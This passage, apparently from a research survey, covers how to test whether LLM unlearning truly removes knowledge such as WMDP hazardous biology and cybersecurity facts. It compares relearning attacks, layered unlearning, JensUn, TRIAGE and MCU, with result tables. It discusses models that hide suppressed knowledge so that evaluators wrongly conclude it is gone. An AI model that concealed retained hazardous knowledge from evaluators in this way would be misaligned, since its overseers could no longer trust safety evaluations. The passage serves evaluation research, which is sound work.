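A low score on V is weaker evidence than a high one. If a model hides each fact separately, training on T will recover T but leave V hidden. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers and then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge was certainly still there. They used other birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than all of them. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect some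 selective hiding, at least in this artificial case.

### When the held-out facts stay hidden

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, designed a method to address this weakness. It divides the forget set into folds and unlearns them in stages. With three folds, A, B and C, it unlearns A while retaining B and C, then A and B while retaining C, and finally all three. Qian and colleagues expect each stage to create a separate mechanism that suppresses knowledge. Relearning C should then remove only the last mechanism and leave A suppressed by the earlier ones.

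They tested this on Zephyr-7B with WMDP, using either multiple-choice questions or raw text for the attack. These are accuracies on the held-out fold, in per cent:

| Attack data | Tested on | RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, questions | Layered RMU, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 41 | 45 | 40 | 49 |
| A | C | 45 | 49 | 50 | 54 |
| B | A | 41 | 48 | 31 | 44 |
| B | C | 46 | 48 | 50 | 54 |
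| C | A | 43 | 50 | 26 | 36 |
| C | B | 39 | 44 | 34 | 42 |

The layered model scores 26% on A, about the level of guessing, after an attack with questions from C, but 44% after an attack with raw text from B. An evaluator who ran only the first attack could conclude that the model had lost its knowledge of A.

Raw text is more likely than a list of questions to break the independence assumption, because a passage about one fact may mention another. But if the texts revealed many answers, they should have helped every model. Qian and colleagues ran the same comparison on a layered version of SimNPO, a relative of NPO. With questions, it scored 40% to 45%, much like ordinary RMU. Switching to raw text didn't change its scores on average. The extra recovery with RMU therefore probably comes from knowledge that was already in the weights.

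The layers protect only against an attacker who lacks the first fold. Relearning A brings C back to 50%, which is higher than with ordinary RMU. Training on a random four-fifths of the facts, as in Deeb and Roger's test, would include some from every fold and would presumably undo all the stages together. The result can therefore depend on how an evaluator divides the facts, and Qian and colleagues sensibly attack with every possible combination of folds.

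*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports much less recovery of held-out facts. Its method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions in the forget set and to match the unmodified model's outputs on other inputs. Both objectives use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so the forgetting loss can't grow without limit. The forget set has 100 questions about five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. The answers are names, dates and places that a model is unlikely to guess.

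One attack fine-tuned the unlearned model on two of the topics and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The unmodified model answered 76% of the whole forget set correctly, which would be about 46 of these 60 if its correct answers were spread evenly across topics, so the attack recovered about a fifth of them. Within the Salem topic, supplying 2 of the 20 questions recovered none of the other 18, supplying 5 recovered 1 of the other 15, and supplying 10 recovered 1 of the other 10.

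These results are encouraging, but the low recovery may reflect a weak attack. The attacks supplied at most 40 questions, compared with 628 facts in Deeb and Roger's, and Singh and colleagues ran them only on JensUn. They did compare JensUn with other methods in their other attacks. For example, fine-tuning on 200 unrelated general-knowledge questions raised a GradDiff model from 2% to 51% on the forget set, while the JensUn model reached 3%.

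The model may also have learned to refuse by topic, in which case training on two topics would leave its refusals on the other three intact. A random split across all five topics would test this. The length of unlearning matters too. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten answers, took a JensUn model unlearned for 200 steps to 23% and one unlearned for 400 steps to 3%.

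### Attacks too small to teach the answers

Another way to rule out new learning is to attack with data from which the model could learn almost nothing. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU-treated Zephyr-7B on five retain-set examples, which raised its accuracy on hazardous biology by 32.5 points to 62.4%, restoring 94% of what it had lost.

The test has 1,273 questions, so the gain amounts to about 414 more correct answers. Five harmless texts can't contain that much biology. Part of the gain may have come from the texts restoring the model's ability to use the multiple-choice format, but skill at guessing wouldn't be enough to reach 62.4%, since models that saw only the answer options in O'Brien and colleagues' check scored 50% to 55%. Almost any never-exposed model would have finished well below 62.4%, so nobody needs to train one to interpret this result.

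The unmodified model's score serves here as a ceiling. It shows how much knowledge there was to recover, but not how much the model could have learned from the attack data. That amount is negligible with five examples, but could be most of the gain with the 305 million tokens of research papers in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. If an unlearned model returned to the ceiling after that much training, the knowledge might have survived in the weights or come from the papers, and comparing its score with the ceiling would not show which. The filtered Wikipedia models show that a model can learn enough from an attack to reach the ceiling.

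No fixed size makes an attack too large to interpret, so it helps to check whether the attack data could plausibly contain what the model gained.

### The same budget for every method

When the attack might teach the model something new, researchers can still compare unlearned models by giving them all the same attack. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* does this with eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each unlearned with a different method on WMDP, and measures how much accuracy each regains. New learning raises all the scores, so a large difference between two healthy models probably reflects how well their unlearning held up. This comparison can rank the methods under that attack, but it can't show whether even the best one removed the knowledge.

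Ranking the methods by smallest gain alone can be misleading, because the top six places would go to methods that either hardly changed the model or wrecked it. The three that hardly changed it gained less than one percentage point, since there was nothing to restore. The three that wrecked it gained at most 1.2 points. The five methods between these extremes gained 5.9 to 30.2 points.

TRIAGE separates these groups by measuring how strongly each weight affects the model's loss on a given kind of text. For the methods that did nothing, this measure barely changed on text about the forgotten subject. In the wrecked models, it changed by 11% to 15% even on ordinary Wikipedia text. In the five models in between, it changed a lot on the forgotten subject and little on ordinary text. Across all eleven models, a larger change on the forgotten subject tended to go with more recovery, so extensive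 changes inside a model do not guarantee removal.

Even among those five, the raw gains aren't quite comparable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, had cut accuracy on the forget set by only 9.3% of its original level, while RMU had cut it by 48.4%, so the DPO model had much less accuracy to regain.

The unmodified model is a useful ceiling. The wrecked models lost 55% to 59% of the original accuracy, which brought them down to the level of guessing. If guessing gives 25%, the original accuracy was about 56% to 61%, and RMU had removed 27 to 29 points. The attack restored 27.4 points, nearly all of that loss. It is still unknown how much of this the attack taught rather than recovered.

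### Matching the starting scores

When two unlearned models start an attack from different scores, one can have the smaller gain and the other the lower final score, as with gradient ascent and GradDiff on TOFU. Part of a gain may also not reflect recovered knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* scores a model by the average probability it gives to the correct answer, and one model started at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, apparently because unlearning had trained it to avoid correct answers. An attack could add almost five points just by removing that tendency.

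The remedy is to save each model after every epoch of unlearning, attack all the saved copies, and compare two that had nearly the same score before the attack. The table compares models unlearned with and without MCU, the paper's method. MCU concentrates the changes in internal directions that vary little between texts. All the models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and the attack was retraining on T.

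| Comparison | Before the attack | After the attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, unmatched: without MCU | 20.2 | 37.2 | 17.0 |
| Cybersecurity, unmatched: with MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 5.7 |
| Cybersecurity, matched: without MCU | 23.6 | 38.9 | 15.3 |
| Cybersecurity, matched: with MCU | 23.9 | 32.6 | 8.7 |
| Biology, matched: without MCU | 23.2 | 29.6 | 6.5 |
| Biology, matched: with MCU | 22.8 | 25.4 | 2.5 |

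In cybersecurity, matching starting points cuts MCU's advantage in gain from 11.3 points to 6.6, while its advantage in final score changes little, from 5.6 points to 6.3. So the difference in starting points had inflated MCU's advantage in gain, but MCU still does better on both measures.

The matched models also had similar loss on ordinary text, which makes it less likely that MCU's model resisted relearning only because it was more damaged. How close either model is to removal has to be judged from the held-out facts. If they are independent, a never-exposed model would score about 25%, and MCU's model scored 25.4% in biology. A similar MCU model scored 28.0% after a different attack, which trained it to reproduce the unmodified model's internal activations on T. Such small differences are hard to interpret because a fifth of the biology set is only about 29 questions.

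### Small trained pairs and later facts

Developers could also measure a real baseline at small sizes and extrapolate. They would train models of several small sizes, each with and without the forget set, apply unlearning to the exposed ones, and calculate the savings at each size. If the savings hardly changed with size, the same value would be a reasonable first guess for a larger model.

Extrapolating from small models becomes much less reliable when the trend is steep. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, token removal's advantage over document filtering rose from a factor of 1.26 at 113 million parameters to 2.16 at about a billion. Going by those two sizes alone, the factor at 100 billion parameters would be about 4 if each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount, and about 6.6 if each multiplies it by the same amount. Large models also train differently. Gemma-2-2B was trained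 on roughly 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in Rathi and Radford's experiments. And researchers can test small models only on a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

A developer could check the extrapolation by leaving out the largest trained pair and predicting its result from the smaller pairs. If that prediction fails, there is little reason to trust a prediction for a model a hundred times larger.

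A full-size model can serve as the never-exposed baseline for facts that postdate its training. If a model's training data ends in June, it contains no reports of an event in September. Researchers could train a copy of the model on September news, apply unlearning to remove that news, and compare how the copy relearns it with how the original model learns it for the first time. This is TOFU's design with real documents instead of invented authors, and it shares TOFU's weakness that the facts enter the model at the end of its training.

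Comparing two successive releases from one developer would avoid that problem if the newer model learned the later facts during pretraining. The older model would never have been exposed to those facts. But the newer model is usually more capable overall, so the comparison could overstate the savings, as in the Korean experiment.

Facts from after the end of training may be more useful as a control inside a single model. Evaluators could have the model unlearn the dates of past events and then attack with half of them, as in Deeb and Roger's test. They could then ask about the other half and about similar events from after the end of training. The model can't recover the later dates, so any gain on them must come from the test format, better guessing or information in the attack data. Subtracting that gain would give a better estimate of recovery than assuming a never-exposed model stays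 at 25%. The two sets of questions would have to be equally easy to guess, which evaluators could check on an older model that had seen neither set of events.
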